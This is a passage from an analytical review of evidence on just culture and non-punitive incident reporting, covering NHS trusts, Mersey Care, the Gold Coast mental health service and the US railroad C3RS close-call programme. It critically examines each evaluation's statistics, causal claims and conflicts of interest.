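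The abstract also states that hospitals with more reports had fewer litigation claims, which would be a rare hint of a benefit to patients. The paper's regression does not support this, because a relationship at least as strong as the one it found would arise by chance about half the time if reports and claims were unrelated (p = 0.49). Only reports of actual harm were significantly related to claims, and hospitals that reported more harm faced more claims, as one would expect if harmed patients sue.

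### Openness and mortality in 137 trusts

Toffolutti and Stuckler (2019), in *A culture of openness is associated with lower mortality rates*, reached a more hopeful result with the same mortality indicator. They studied 137 acute trusts from 2012 to 2014 and scored each for openness. After adjusting for hospitals' operating capacity, they found that mortality was 6.48 percent lower for each additional point on the openness scale.

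Openness here means that staff speak up freely about anything that could harm a patient and feel able to question their seniors, so it is broader than freedom from punishment. The score came from the NHS staff survey, according to Todesco's *When Doctors and Nurses Can Disclose and Discuss Errors*, an article published by the researchers' university. The study therefore measured what staff thought of their NHS trust, not how many incidents they reported. Of the score's components, good procedures for reporting errors and close calls had the strongest link with mortality.

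The abstract's closing claim that greater openness "has improved health care quality" is stronger than the study can support. The data stop in 2014, before the national effort to make hospitals more open began in 2016, so the study did not evaluate a reform. It compared more open hospitals with less open ones, so better staffing or management could explain both the openness and the lower mortality, as in the American studies of safety culture. Adjusting for operating capacity would only partly solve this problem. High mortality could also make staff more guarded, because officials use SHMI to flag hospitals that may be performing poorly, as Howell and colleagues note.

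The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. Todesco reports that the openness score rose from 13.63 in 2012 to 16.49 in 2014. If the mortality estimate uses the same scale, and if openness caused the whole difference in mortality, the rise would have cut hospital deaths in England by about 17 percent in two years. Few safety programmes have been credited with anything close to that. SHMI cannot show whether deaths fell that much, because it compares each trust with the national norm at the time.

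Todesco suggests that openness works partly by making hospitals respond to errors. The evidence is a correlation of 0.84 between the openness score and the share of staff who said their trust took action after an error. But both measures are based on staff opinion, so they would tend to be correlated anyway.

Together with Howell's near-zero correlation, the study suggests that staff opinion of a hospital is a better guide to its mortality than its number of incident reports, although the two analyses covered different years and used different adjustments. A stronger test of causation would be to track trusts over time and check whether mortality later fell most where openness had risen most.

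### Deliberate attempts to increase reporting

Researchers have a better chance of separating cause from coincidence when a hospital's effort to increase reporting has a known start date. Cochrane's 2012 review *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* examined such efforts. According to its summary, the reviewers accepted randomized trials, before-and-after studies with a comparison group, and interrupted time series, but found only four eligible studies, none randomized.

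Reporting rose significantly in two of the four studies. One was the only study with a comparison group. The other was a time series in which the improvement became significant only after nine months, so a short evaluation would have missed it. The remaining two found no significant change. The Cochrane review drew no conclusions for practice and examined only whether reporting increased, not whether patients benefited.

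Studies with weaker designs show much larger effects. *Interventions to improve reporting of medication errors in hospitals* (Gleeson, Dalton and colleagues, 2019) covers 17 studies, 15 of which compared a hospital with its own past and had no comparison group. The table shows three of these, followed by the one study that had a comparison group.

| Setting | Reports before | Reports after | Ratio |
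|---|---|---|---|
| US community hospital | 14.3 a month | 72.5 a month | 5.1 |
| Saudi intensive care department | 27.4 a month | 95.4 a month | 3.5 |
| Anaesthesia department, US children's hospital (close calls only) | 1.33 a month | 50 a month | 38 |
| Australia, sites with the programme | 82.8 per 10,000 bed days | 189.6 per 10,000 bed days | 2.3 |
| Australia, comparison sites | 54.5 per 10,000 bed days | 101.0 per 10,000 bed days | 1.9 |

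The US community hospital is the closest to a test of just culture because it set out to build a non-punitive culture. But it also introduced a new reporting system, staff education and a team to deal with medication errors, so the change in attitude towards blame may have contributed little to the fivefold rise.

The Australian programme gave staff training, newsletters with feedback and a redesigned reporting system. Reports more than doubled, but they also nearly doubled at the comparison sites. If reporting at the programme's sites would otherwise have grown in the same proportion, the programme raised it by about 24 percent, not the 129 percent that a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest. The other studies in the table may include similar background growth, but nobody can tell how much.

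Some of the studies that Gleeson and colleagues reviewed also recorded how much harm the reported errors caused, but those figures still depend on which errors staff chose to report.

In *How effective are incident-reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) examined studies that compared reporting systems with other ways of detecting errors, and found little evidence that reporting was better at identifying hazards. They found that reporting systems had helped to improve how hospitals delivered care, but found little evidence that even good systems led to better outcomes for patients.

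Processes of care did change, which is some evidence in favour of reporting. Those changes may have been too small or too local to affect patients measurably, or few studies may have been able to detect an effect. But if chart review or patient monitoring finds hazards just as well, a hospital could learn of many of them without first persuading staff that they won't be punished.

### From reports to changes in care

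More reports can reduce harm only if someone acts on them, and hospitals often do very little. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3 percent of reports, once processed, contained a written recommendation for preventing a recurrence. Additional reports would produce recommendations at an even lower rate if the people who process them were already overstretched.

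England's national review had a similar limit. In 2021–22, about 12,700 reports, or 0.5 percent of the total, concerned death or severe harm and so received a rapid clinical review. More than 70 percent of incidents caused no harm. Staff might report close calls and harmless slips more freely under a just culture, but most of those reports would not have received this review. Hospitals could still act on them locally, and the national team could search them for patterns.

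Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, asked people who take part in incident reviews why these reviews do not prevent more harm. They spoke to 99 Australian health service staff and 11 international experts, most of whom also completed a survey. Ninety-five percent of those surveyed considered the reviews valuable for safety, but only 68 percent agreed that the reviews help prevent an incident from happening again, and only 57 percent thought the recommendations were aimed at the right part of the health system.

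In interviews, participants said that review teams came to feel powerless to change the wider system, so they proposed weaker measures that needed fewer resources. Reviewers also seldom shared what they had learned, and hospitals varied in whether they checked that recommendations were carried out. Participants said that blame and reluctance to report persisted in some hospitals despite strong efforts to end them.

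These opinions, from people who volunteered to take part, do not measure how often reviews fail. But most participants work on incident reviews or depend on the results, so one would expect them to judge the reviews generously, which makes their doubts more credible.

If they are right, a hospital that already has more reports than it can use would gain more from acting on them than from collecting more. A hospital whose managers are eager to fix problems but never hear about them would benefit more from additional reports. None of the national or international comparisons separates these two kinds of hospital, so a benefit limited to the second kind might not show up in the average.

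### Evaluations of just culture itself

Research on just culture has mostly measured its effects on staff. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* covers 44 studies, published between January 2021 and July 2026, of how organizations treat health workers after a patient safety incident. Forty measured the workers' distress or recovery, and 21 measured professional consequences such as burnout or a wish to leave. Five looked at other safety-related outcomes, one looked at disclosure, and none followed incident reporting prospectively.

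Workers who were treated fairly and supportively generally had less distress and recovered better. Most of the studies surveyed workers only once, so distressed workers may have judged their employers more harshly. The category of safety-related outcomes is also broad enough to include a survey in which nurses described constructive changes in their own practice.

The reviewers found few safety studies partly because they were looking for research on "second victims", health workers who suffer after involvement in an error. An evaluation that counted injuries but ignored staff distress could fall outside their criteria. They also had no usable access to CINAHL, a major nursing database, or Embase, a large medical one.

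A broader search for just-culture and restorative programmes described between 2000 and 2024 turned up 36 interventions, and the picture was similar. The reported outcomes fell into seven groups, of which one was patient safety. The others were:

- staff knowledge and confidence
- communication and engagement in incident reporting
- engagement and support from leaders
- a shift towards a just, learning and safety culture
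- continuous improvement in processes
- benefits to the organization

The search included studies and quality-improvement reports of any design, so a listed outcome does not mean that a controlled comparison found less harm. Many of the 36 were existing safety programmes that hospitals used to put just culture into practice. As at the Truman hospital, it was hard to tell which activities had produced the successes. McKay, Innes and Hope (2025), in *Just culture in healthcare settings*, reviewed 23 empirical studies and linked just culture to more reporting and a better safety culture, but these findings also do not show whether harm fell.

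*From blame to learning*, an Egyptian study of training for head nurses, is a good example of current study designs. All 70 head nurses at an 800-bed hospital in Cairo attended eight 90- to 120-minute sessions over a month. They practised distinguishing errors from reckless acts, giving feedback without blame and filling in mock incident reports. Before and after the course, the researchers surveyed the head nurses and 400 staff nurses at the hospital.

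The staff nurses completed a nine-item questionnaire about keeping silent, scored from 9 to 45. One item was whether they hesitate to raise a safety issue because they fear the consequences. The average score fell from 31.8 to 19.7, a drop of a third of the scale's range. The researchers also found significant increases in the frequency and accuracy of error reporting.

These effects are remarkably large for a month of classes that the staff nurses did not attend. The study had no comparison group, and the hospital was also working to meet the patient-safety requirements of Egypt's health accreditation authority. The nurses may also have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. The researchers stayed in the room while the nurses filled in the forms before the course, and by the second round the nurses' managers had just been taught about the dangers of silence.

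The researchers measured reporting with a 27-item questionnaire rather than by counting reports. The score combined how often nurses said they reported errors with their attitudes, the barriers they saw and the support they felt they had, so a nurse could score higher without filing any more reports. The published table that sorts the 70 head nurses by level of knowledge accounts for only 50 of them.

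A better design would not have cost much more. The hospital could have trained 35 randomly chosen head nurses a few months before the other 35, and compared the number of incident reports from the two groups' units in the meantime. This would have shown whether nurses had changed their behavior or only their survey answers.

Measuring harm would have been much harder. Bierbaum and colleagues put the share of patients harmed by medical care at 12 percent internationally. If just culture cut this by a tenth, to 10.8 percent, researchers would need to review the records of about 11,000 patients with the reform and 11,000 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If it cut harm by a third, about 900 records in each group would be enough. Both studies would need more records in practice, because patients on the same ward share staff and hazards. A single hospital could manage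 the smaller study, but the larger one would probably need many hospitals and a national funder.

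## Restorative just culture at two mental health services

Mersey Care, an NHS trust in the Liverpool area, and the public mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast have both adopted restorative just culture and published evaluations of it. Mersey Care disciplined far fewer staff and reported large savings. On the Gold Coast, staff felt better supported and incident reviews produced more recommendations. Neither evaluation measured whether fewer patients came to harm.

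### The reform at Mersey Care

Mersey Care provides mental health, learning disability and community services, including a high-security hospital. In 2014 it was disciplining an unusually large number of staff. Managers first tried to speed up the disciplinary process and added training in personnel matters, but this did not bring the improvement they wanted.

Amanda Oates became Mersey Care's director of workforce in January 2015. In *Amanda Oates, Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust*, an interview with MiP, a union for health service managers, she said about 4 percent of staff faced disciplinary action each year. More than half of the investigations found no case to answer. Staff regularly lied in hearings, and Oates concluded that this was because they did not expect fair treatment.

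Staff also kept bad news from managers out of fear. Mersey Care later took over Liverpool Community Health, a failing trust, and Oates found that only one employee there had raised a concern about care standards with managers in four years. Others had gone to the regulator or members of parliament.

The new approach began in 2016 as a pilot in the division that runs secure services. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, describe the changes that Mersey Care made over 18 months:

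- Managers held conversations with everyone an incident had affected, in place of investigations of a supposed offender.
- They stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat.
- The trust cut judgmental language from its personnel policies and incident reviews, though a good deal of it remained.
- The first review of an incident took place within 72 hours instead of five working days, and staff had easier access to counselling.
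- Volunteers became just-culture "ambassadors", and an internal website carried stories of mistakes and what staff had learned from them.

The pilot started with a decision tree for judging staff, the kind of tool Sidney Dekker criticizes. Oates and the unions replaced it with principles that gave personnel staff more discretion. This probably made it easier to take circumstances into account, but discretion can make it harder for employees to predict what will follow a report.

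### What the Mersey Care evaluation measured

Kaur and colleagues spent nine days at the trust immediately after the 18 months ended. They examined its accounts, policies and personnel data and interviewed senior staff, including the chief executive, the finance head, the deputy medical director and the chair of the staff unions. Interviewees described more trust, less stress and greater willingness to speak up. The researchers acknowledge that interviewing front-line staff, whose fear of blame prompted the reform, would have been valuable.

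The evaluation was not independent. Oates and the chief executive, Joe Rafferty, led the reform and gave interviews for the study. Both are among the paper's five authors, and so is Dekker. According to the paper, the researchers had no role in putting the reform into practice. This cannot be true of Oates and Rafferty, and the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the NHS, credits Dekker with helping to design the pilot.

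The clearest change was a 44 percent drop in disciplinary and suspension cases in the trust's two operational units, from 66 before the reform to 37 after it. The other results are harder to interpret.

Reports of adverse events rose by between 7 and 18 percent a year from 2014 to 2017, a total increase of between 23 and 64 percent. Kaur and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of openness because they assume that the true number of incidents stayed about the same. They did not test this assumption, and the increase began before the reform, when reporting was growing across the NHS.

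Requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year in 2014 and 2015 to 378 in 2016 and 2017. Like incident reports, requests depend both on how much distress people are in and on how willing they are to mention it.

The rise in sickness absence slowed. The researchers estimated the improvement at half a percentage point at first and a full point in 2017. Staff turnover fell too, but it had been falling since early 2015, and Mersey Care was also taking part in a national programme to retain staff.

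### From salary costs to a saving of £2.5 million

The estimate that made the reform famous among NHS managers is based on the trust's accounts. Kaur and colleagues removed the costs of services that Mersey Care had acquired and adjusted for inflation. For the total operating costs column below, they also spread out a one-off write-down from 2016–17.

| Financial year | Salary costs | Total operating costs |
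|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | £157 million | £212 million |
| 2015–16 | £157 million | £220 million |
| 2016–17 | £143 million | £218 million |
| 2017–18 | £154 million | £216 million |

The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Salary costs averaged £157 million in the first two years and about £148 million in the last two, a difference of £9 million.
2. The researchers turn this into a saving of £4 million a year.
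3. They add about £1 million, made up of £270,000 less in legal costs and £700,000 less in termination costs.
4. They assume that the reform caused half of the total.

*(£4 million + £1 million) × ½ = £2.5 million*

The result is about 1 percent of the trust's total costs. It depends on the assumption in the last step that the reform caused half of the savings, which the researchers call conservative but do not derive from any data. The reform was worth £500,000 if it caused a tenth of the savings and £5 million if it caused all of them.

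The second step looks like a mistake, because a difference between two yearly averages is already a yearly figure and doesn't need to be divided by two. Without that division, the final estimate would rise to about £5 million, but it would be no more believable, because the salary savings themselves are doubtful.

Salary costs fell by £14 million in one year and rose by £11 million in the next. A gradual change in culture would be unlikely to produce that pattern. By 2017–18 the salary bill was only £3 million below its level before the reform, and without the adjustment for inflation it was higher than in either of the earlier years. The correction for acquisitions is a more likely source of error. It reduced the 2017–18 salary bill by £44 million, so a 10 percent error in it would be larger than the saving the researchers were trying to find.

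Only about 4 percent of the £4 million can be traced to specific effects of the reform. Kaur and colleagues found savings of about £110,000 from lower sickness costs and £50,000 from fewer suspensions on full pay. They attributed the rest partly to higher productivity, which they did not measure. Total operating costs averaged £216 million in the two years before the reform and £217 million in the two years after. The trust may have saved on salaries and spent the money elsewhere, but in that case it is unclear whether restorative justice reduced its running costs.

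A narrower estimate would count only the savings obviously connected to discipline and sickness. Adding the legal and termination costs to the £160,000 gives about £1.1 million, before allowing for other causes. This is closer to the saving reported at a Welsh health board with more than 16,000 employees, which also cut back on investigations. In *The last resort* (2024), Cooper, Teoh and colleagues estimated that the board saved £738,133 a year, although most of them also worked for the board.

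Kaur and colleagues warn that their figures cover a short period and that they had no benchmark to check them against. In a later book chapter, de Boer and Kaptein call the evidence of economic benefits anecdotal, which seems fair.

### Later claims about discipline

Mersey Care has since reported much larger falls in disciplinary cases. The figures cover different periods and do not all count the same thing.

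| Source | Period | Change in discipline | Change in workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | January 2016 to December 2017 | Disciplinary cases down 59% | More than doubled |
| Trust's account for NHS England | Two years, to about 2019 | Investigations down 54% | More than doubled |
| MiP interview | To about 2019 | Share of staff disciplined down from about 4% to 0.5% a year | More than doubled |
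| FE News | 2016 to October 2020 | Investigations down 85%, suspensions down 95% | Up 135% |
| Rafferty's slides | 2016 to 2023 | 1,972 investigations "avoided" | Up 218% |

The trust's account appears in NHS England's *Workforce Race Equality Standard (WRES)*, a collection of case studies. The 2020 claim comes from an FE News article about the restorative just culture courses that Mersey Care runs with Northumbria University. The trust therefore had courses to promote by then, and de Boer worked for Northumbria.

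The fall in the number of cases seems real, and acquisitions cannot explain it, since a larger workforce should produce more cases. But acquisitions make the figures per employee unreliable. Mersey Care grew from 3,000 staff in 2016 to 11,000 in 2021, according to the NHS North West Leadership Academy's *Sustaining cultural improvement through change*. If a trust disciplines 4 percent of its 3,500 staff each year and takes over a community service with 4,000 staff, of whom 1 percent face discipline, the combined rate is 2.4 percent. That is a fall of 40 percent, even though neither workforce is treated any differently.

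The claim of 1,972 avoided investigations is even weaker. Rafferty (2024), in *Mersey Care’s Journey to Restorative Just Culture*, plots yearly investigations on a scale that stops at 100, so ending all of them for eight years would have avoided at most 800. The total appears to be based on an assumption that investigations would otherwise have multiplied as the trust took over other organizations.

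Some of the figures also conflict. In the Ombudsman's account, 40 percent of staff faced discipline each year, ten times Oates's figure and probably a misplaced decimal point. The trust told NHS England that it had saved £1.7 million on clinical suspensions and cover for the suspended staff, but Kaur and colleagues put the saving from suspensions on full pay at about £50,000 a year. The cost of cover might explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

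Even an accurate count of suspensions and investigations would not show that care had become safer, because managers can lower the numbers by choosing to suspend or investigate fewer people. The Welsh health board, for example, told managers to treat investigations as a last resort, trained 128 people and recorded a 71 percent fall within 13 months.

Mersey Care still had good reason to make its reforms. Most of the people it used to investigate had no case to answer, and Oates describes some of them as having suffered terribly. Sparing staff that suffering is worthwhile even if it has no effect on patients, but a count of suspensions cannot establish that the reforms also benefited patients.

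### Evidence about Mersey Care's patients

Formal complaints come closest to measuring what patients experienced. According to the Ombudsman, the trust received 646 in 2016–17, 415 in 2017–18 and 338 in 2018–19. That is a fall of 48 percent, even though the trust was growing. But complaints, like incident reports, depend on people choosing to make them, and over the same period the trust was resolving more grievances without a formal investigation.

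The health regulator's inspections, which are independent of the trust, had mixed results. The Care Quality Commission's *Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust remains rated good following CQC inspection* covers visits in the winter of 2022–23. The ratings for safety and effectiveness both fell from good to "requires improvement", while the trust kept its top rating for leadership and gained one for caring. Inspectors praised the culture and found staff proud to work there. They also found high levels of absence and many vacancies across most services, six or seven years after a reform meant to reduce both.

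The ratings show that a trust can be widely admired for its culture and still fall short on safety, but they are weak evidence that the reform failed. The inspectors' main examples of poor conditions were a building in disrepair and shared dormitories, which have little to do with blame, and the trust had by then absorbed services from other organizations. A 2025 assessment on the Care Quality Commission's *Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2025) page rated safety as good in the service it covered and noted that staff reported incidents and learned from them.

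Rafferty's slides compare Mersey Care's incident reports with those of neighbouring trusts between October 2021 and September 2022 and present the result as a sign of a positive safety culture. This is better than having no comparison, but the data cover a single year long after the reform began, so they cannot show whether Mersey Care already reported more than its neighbours in 2015. They also measure how many incidents were reported rather than how much harm occurred.

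No independent evaluation of the reform's effect on patients seems to have been published. The trust had a good opportunity for one because it tried the new approach in one division before extending it to the others. NHS England's *Just and learning culture central to improving care* records that incident reports rose and suspensions fell at the pilot sites, but gives no figures for the divisions still waiting to adopt the approach. The trust presumably had the data for a simple study comparing injuries from assaults or restraint in the two groups before and after the pilot began.

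### Incident reviews on the Gold Coast

The Gold Coast service treats mental illness and addiction in a population of about 600,000. Its evaluation covered more of the process than Mersey Care's did, from how staff felt to the changes the service proposed after an incident.

In November 2018 the service introduced a new way of responding to serious incidents. *Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion, second victim experiences and quality* (Turner, Sveticic and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. A weekly meeting decides which incidents need a review. Specially trained colleagues offer support to the staff involved. The review team includes people who treated the patient, whereas the older method, root cause analysis, relied on outsiders. The team asks the family for its account and suggestions, reviews the patient's care, including what went well, and then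 writes recommendations.

The service surveyed its clinical staff in 2017 and again in 2019, and about half of the workforce replied each time.

| Staff who | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| feared disciplinary action | 34.9% | 27.3% |
| felt blamed when involved in an event | 20.3% | 16.5% |
| trusted the hospital to handle events fairly | 25.3% | 40.3% |
| thought it treated incidents as opportunities to improve | 43.2% | 56.8% |
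| said it offered resources to help them recover | 42.2% | 62.2% |

Opinions of the employer improved by 14 to 20 points, but fear and blame fell by only 4 to 8. If just culture works by making people less afraid to report, the changes in fear and blame are more relevant. Turner and colleagues report every change in the table as statistically significant. A simple comparison of the percentages does not support this for blame, because a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. The researchers may have compared average scores instead. Even in 2019, most staff did not say they trusted the hospital to be fair.

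The researchers also compared the 39 incidents the service reviewed in the two years before the change with the 19 it reviewed in the year after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that produced recommendations | 78.1% | 100% |
| Recommendations per incident | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Recommendations that auditors graded weak | 73.2% | 61.3% |
| Recommendations with a plan to check that staff had carried them out | 64.8% | 96.0% |
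| Recommendations with a plan to check that they had worked | 7.0% | 22.7% |

The direction of the change is not in doubt, but the first percentage does not match the stated number of incidents: 30 of 39 reviews would be 76.9 percent, and 31 would be 79.5 percent.

Auditors graded each recommendation by how much it relied on people remembering to do the right thing. A new policy or a warning counted as weak. A moderate recommendation, such as better software or more staff, changed the system but still depended on individual vigilance. A strong one simplified a process, standardized care or strengthened clinical governance. After the change, auditors still graded only 8 percent of recommendations as strong, while the review teams rated 16.7 percent of their own as strong.

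The gain is more impressive in absolute numbers. The percentages imply that the earlier reviews produced about 19 recommendations of moderate or better strength, or one for every two incidents, and the later reviews about 29, or three for every two. If the service acted on them, it made considerably more worthwhile changes after each incident than before.

*Insights from experiences of implementation of RJC* (2022) is a podcast from the Clinical Excellence Commission, the patient-safety agency of New South Wales. In it, a speaker from the Gold Coast questions the grading scale, saying that in their experience several weaker recommendations can build on one another and have a substantial effect. This is plausible in mental health care, where much depends on conversations and there is little equipment to redesign, but the evaluation did not test whether such combinations work.

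There are several reasons to be careful about crediting the improvement to restorative just culture:

- **Different incidents.** Suicides fell from 87 percent of the incidents reviewed before the change to 42 percent afterwards, while suicide attempts rose from 5 percent to 37 percent. A patient who survives can help to explain what happened, which may make it easier to think of improvements.
- **Grading to the guide.** The new approach came with a guide to writing recommendations that were specific, measurable and strong. The auditors then used much the same criteria to grade them. Some of the improvement may be in how reviewers worded their recommendations.
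- **Insiders.** Twelve of the 13 authors had a post at the service, and the other was Dekker.
- **No earlier audit of the process.** The researchers checked how well the 19 later reviews involved families and staff, but did not do the same for the earlier ones. Only 11 of the 19 had a record of seeking the views of patients or their carers.

*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, the systematic review of 44 studies, also concluded that an uncontrolled comparison like this limits how much of the improvement researchers can attribute to the new approach.

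### Why better recommendations may not reduce harm

The Gold Coast evaluation measured what reviewers wrote and planned, not whether the service carried out their recommendations or whether these protected patients. Encouragingly, nearly all of the later recommendations came with a plan to check that staff had acted on them. But more than three-quarters had no plan to check whether the action had helped, so in most cases the service would not have known.

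Still, this is better evidence than a rise in incident reports, because hospitals often don't use those reports. A service that produces three useful recommendations where it used to produce one is more likely to prevent the next incident, if it has the money and staff to act on them.

Suicides would be the obvious independent measure, but one service has too few to settle the question. The service reviewed 34 in the two years before the change, or 17 a year. At that rate, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall would require roughly 20 years of data before a reform and another 20 after it. The service reviewed eight suicides in the year after the change, but this does not show that deaths halved, because the figures count reviews and the service had changed how it chose incidents to review.

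### The suicide-prevention programme

The Gold Coast service had also begun a large suicide prevention effort under Zero Suicide, an American framework that aims to prevent all suicides among people in contact with a health service. From December 2016 it placed many patients who had attempted suicide on a standard pathway of care. Clinicians helped each patient write a safety plan, discussed how to keep lethal means out of reach and arranged to see the patient within 48 hours of discharge.

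Restorative just culture was part of the Zero Suicide effort from the start. In the Clinical Excellence Commission's *Journey to RJC*, Kathryn Turner, who led the evaluation of the incident reviews, traces her interest in restorative just culture to the decision to adopt Zero Suicide. Staff who fear blame for a patient's death may be reluctant to take on a programme whose stated goal is no patient suicides. The two reforms therefore made sense together, but introducing them together makes it very hard to separate their effects.

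It is difficult to accept Turner and colleagues' statement that they know of no other change in policy or culture that could account for their results. Before the new reviews began, the service had trained all its clinical staff in the suicide-prevention pathway, started a peer-support scheme and largely abandoned root cause analysis. Any of these changes could have made staff feel better supported by 2019.

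The pathway has produced the most encouraging results for patients at either service. Stapelberg, Sveticic and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy of the Zero Suicide framework in reducing recurrent suicide attempts*, followed 737 visits to emergency departments after a suicide attempt in the second half of 2017. Patients returned after another attempt within 90 days in 14 percent of cases where clinicians had placed them on the pathway and 23 percent of cases where clinicians had not. The estimated reduction in risk was 35 percent in a longer analysis that adjusted for age, earlier attempts and diagnosis.

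Clinicians did not assign patients to the pathway at random. Some patients stayed off it because they declined follow-up or a clinician doubted it would help. People with personality disorders, who were at much higher risk of another attempt, were also less likely to be on it. The statistical adjustments account for some of these differences but not for a patient's willingness to accept care.

Even if the whole reduction is real, it is not evidence for restorative just culture. All of these patients attended the same service, with the same managers and the same attitude to blame, so the culture cannot explain why one group did better than the other. The 90-day comparison also ended before the new incident reviews began.

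A change in culture could in principle affect a broader measure, the suicide rate among the service's patients. Turner, Pisani and colleagues (2022) report in *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* that this rate has fallen by 23 percent since the pathway began, on a three-year rolling average, but they advise caution because the number of deaths is small. The new reviews started nearly two years into that period. The pathway, the reviews, the training and chance could all have contributed, and a single service's death rate is not enough to determine how much each did. A better test would compare the Gold Coast with services that adopted the same pathway but kept reviewing incidents in the old way.

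## Confidential close-call reporting on US railroads

Harm is easier to measure on railroads than in a mental health service, because derailments are common and hard to hide. In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates US rail safety, began testing the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). The system protects workers from discipline for many of the mistakes they report. Evaluators compared accident records before and after the first four railroads joined. At one railroad, derailments fell sharply, while a similar site without the system did not improve. The evidence from the other three is much weaker, and one of them showed no effect.

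### How the system works

US railroads had long relied on discipline to enforce safety rules, and the law gave workers and managers a reason to blame each other. Under a 1908 statute, injured railroad workers can collect compensation only if they prove the railroad was negligent, and the amount depends on their own share of the fault. Accidents caused by human error had declined little in the decade before 2002. The Federal Railroad Administration's accident database recorded what had happened but not why, and the agency's researchers thought the workers involved could explain the causes.

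Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, describe a process with five steps:

1. A worker who sees or causes a close call reports it to a neutral third party outside the railroad. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a federal agency, first filled this role. NASA, which runs a similar scheme for aviation, later took over.
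2. Analysts there interview the worker if they need more detail, combine reports of the same event, and remove names and other identifying information.
3. A peer review team at the railroad looks for the causes. It usually consists of union representatives, managers and an FRA inspector, who keep asking why each thing happened until they reach something the railroad can change.
4. The team recommends corrective action. It can make some small changes itself, while senior managers decide on those that need money or a new company rule.
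5. The railroad tracks the results and tells its workforce what it has done.

Workers get two kinds of protection in return. The third party does not tell the railroad who was involved. If the railroad already knows, a written agreement between the unions, management and FRA bars discipline for certain events. A typical example is a run-through switch, in which a train damages a switch by passing through it while it is set for another track. The crew must tell the railroad promptly, so that someone can repair the switch, and must also file a report. FRA waives the rule that would otherwise require the railroad to revoke the engineer's certification.

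At the three pilot sites with data, the railroads knew who had made the report in 44 percent of 1,630 cases. The other 56 percent included speeding and near collisions. Ranney and colleagues conclude that the railroads would not have learned of these events without the reporting system.

C3RS is a non-punitive reporting system, but it still partly ties punishment to outcome, which David Marx objected to. For events the railroad already knows about, protection generally ends if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a federal reporting threshold, which was $9,200 in 2010. A crew that derails a car can therefore be protected or open to discipline for the same mistake, depending on how much damage it causes.

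### Results at the four pilot sites

Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak joined between 2007 and 2011, most of them with only part of their network. FRA's recruiters had approached three other railroads without success. Ranney and colleagues studied each pilot for about five years and labeled the pilots Sites 1 to 4 in an order that conceals which railroad is which.

FRA paid for both the programme and the evaluation, and the same federal research centre supplied separate teams for the two. The railroads commented on drafts. An outside statistician checked the analyses from 2012 onwards.

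| Site | Measure | Before, or low use | After, or high use | Change | Change at comparison site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-factors derailments per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9% |
| 2 | Derailments from damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | No data |
| 2 | Injuries to transportation staff, per month | 9.29 | 7.60 | −18% | No data |
| 3 | Yard derailments of all causes, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% | No data |
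| 4 | Human-factors derailments, per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | −41% | −39% |
| 4 | Derailments of all causes, per year | 22 | 15 | −32% | −40% |

A human-factors derailment is one that the railroad attributes mainly to something an employee did, such as lining a switch the wrong way. The figures include minor derailments that railroads do not have to report to FRA.

### Site 1

The fall in derailments at Site 1 is the best evidence so far from any of these industries that protecting people who report mistakes can reduce harm. The derailment count does not depend on anyone filing a close-call report, and there was a comparison site. The counts are also large, with the published statistics implying about 205 derailments before the first corrective actions and 137 afterwards. The rate fell by 46 percent relative to the comparison site, with uncertainty from chance alone giving a range of about 27 to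 60 percent.

The site's corrective actions could plausibly have had such an effect. The site put a camera in a part of the yard where a foreman had thrown a switch without seeing that a train was still there. It fitted reflective targets to switches so crews could see which way the switches were set. It also wrote a new policy to make sure maintenance workers removed their derails, which are devices that push a train off the track to protect people working there.

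Three things could nevertheless have exaggerated the system's effect:

- **A bad starting point.** Site 1 began with more than twice the comparison site's derailment rate, so it had more room to improve. Even after the fall, its rate was higher. The earlier period lasted three and a half years, though, so one unlucky year cannot explain it.
- **Another safety programme.** The site began a second large safety programme at about the time its close-call reporting slowed, in the second year. The evaluators rejected one possible comparison site because it had a competing programme, but the second programme at Site 1 may have overlapped with most of the period in which derailments were lower.
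- **Missing derailments.** The railroad's managers believed that C3RS could affect only human-factors derailments, so they supplied no data on the rest. If derailments from track and equipment faults had fallen too, something other than C3RS was probably improving the yard. If they had risen, investigators might have started to blame the track for accidents they once blamed on crews, as managers trying to be less punitive easily could.

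Earlier results make it less likely that the choice of comparison site produced the finding. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2012) appears to describe the same railroad but uses a different measure, the number of cars moved between incidents. That number rose by 31 percent, a result of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.055). Neither of the two comparison sites used at that stage improved.

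The drop in close-call reports about derailments at Site 1 adds little evidence that derailments fell there. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Continued Improvements at One C3RS Site* (2015), whose figures match those for Site 1, presents this 36 percent drop as independent confirmation that derailments had fallen. But Ranney and colleagues found that reports of all kinds fell by 37 percent at this site, so the drop in derailment reports is no larger than one would expect from workers reporting less overall.

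The same 2015 summary counted a 31 percent fall in decertifications (withdrawals of engineers' licences for breaking certain operating rules) as a safety gain. Ranney and colleagues later rejected this measure because an engineer who files a protected report keeps the licence, so the count could fall even if engineers broke the rules as often as before. Speeding was the most common subject of close-call reports across the four sites, but the evaluators never found a reliable way to measure whether it had declined.

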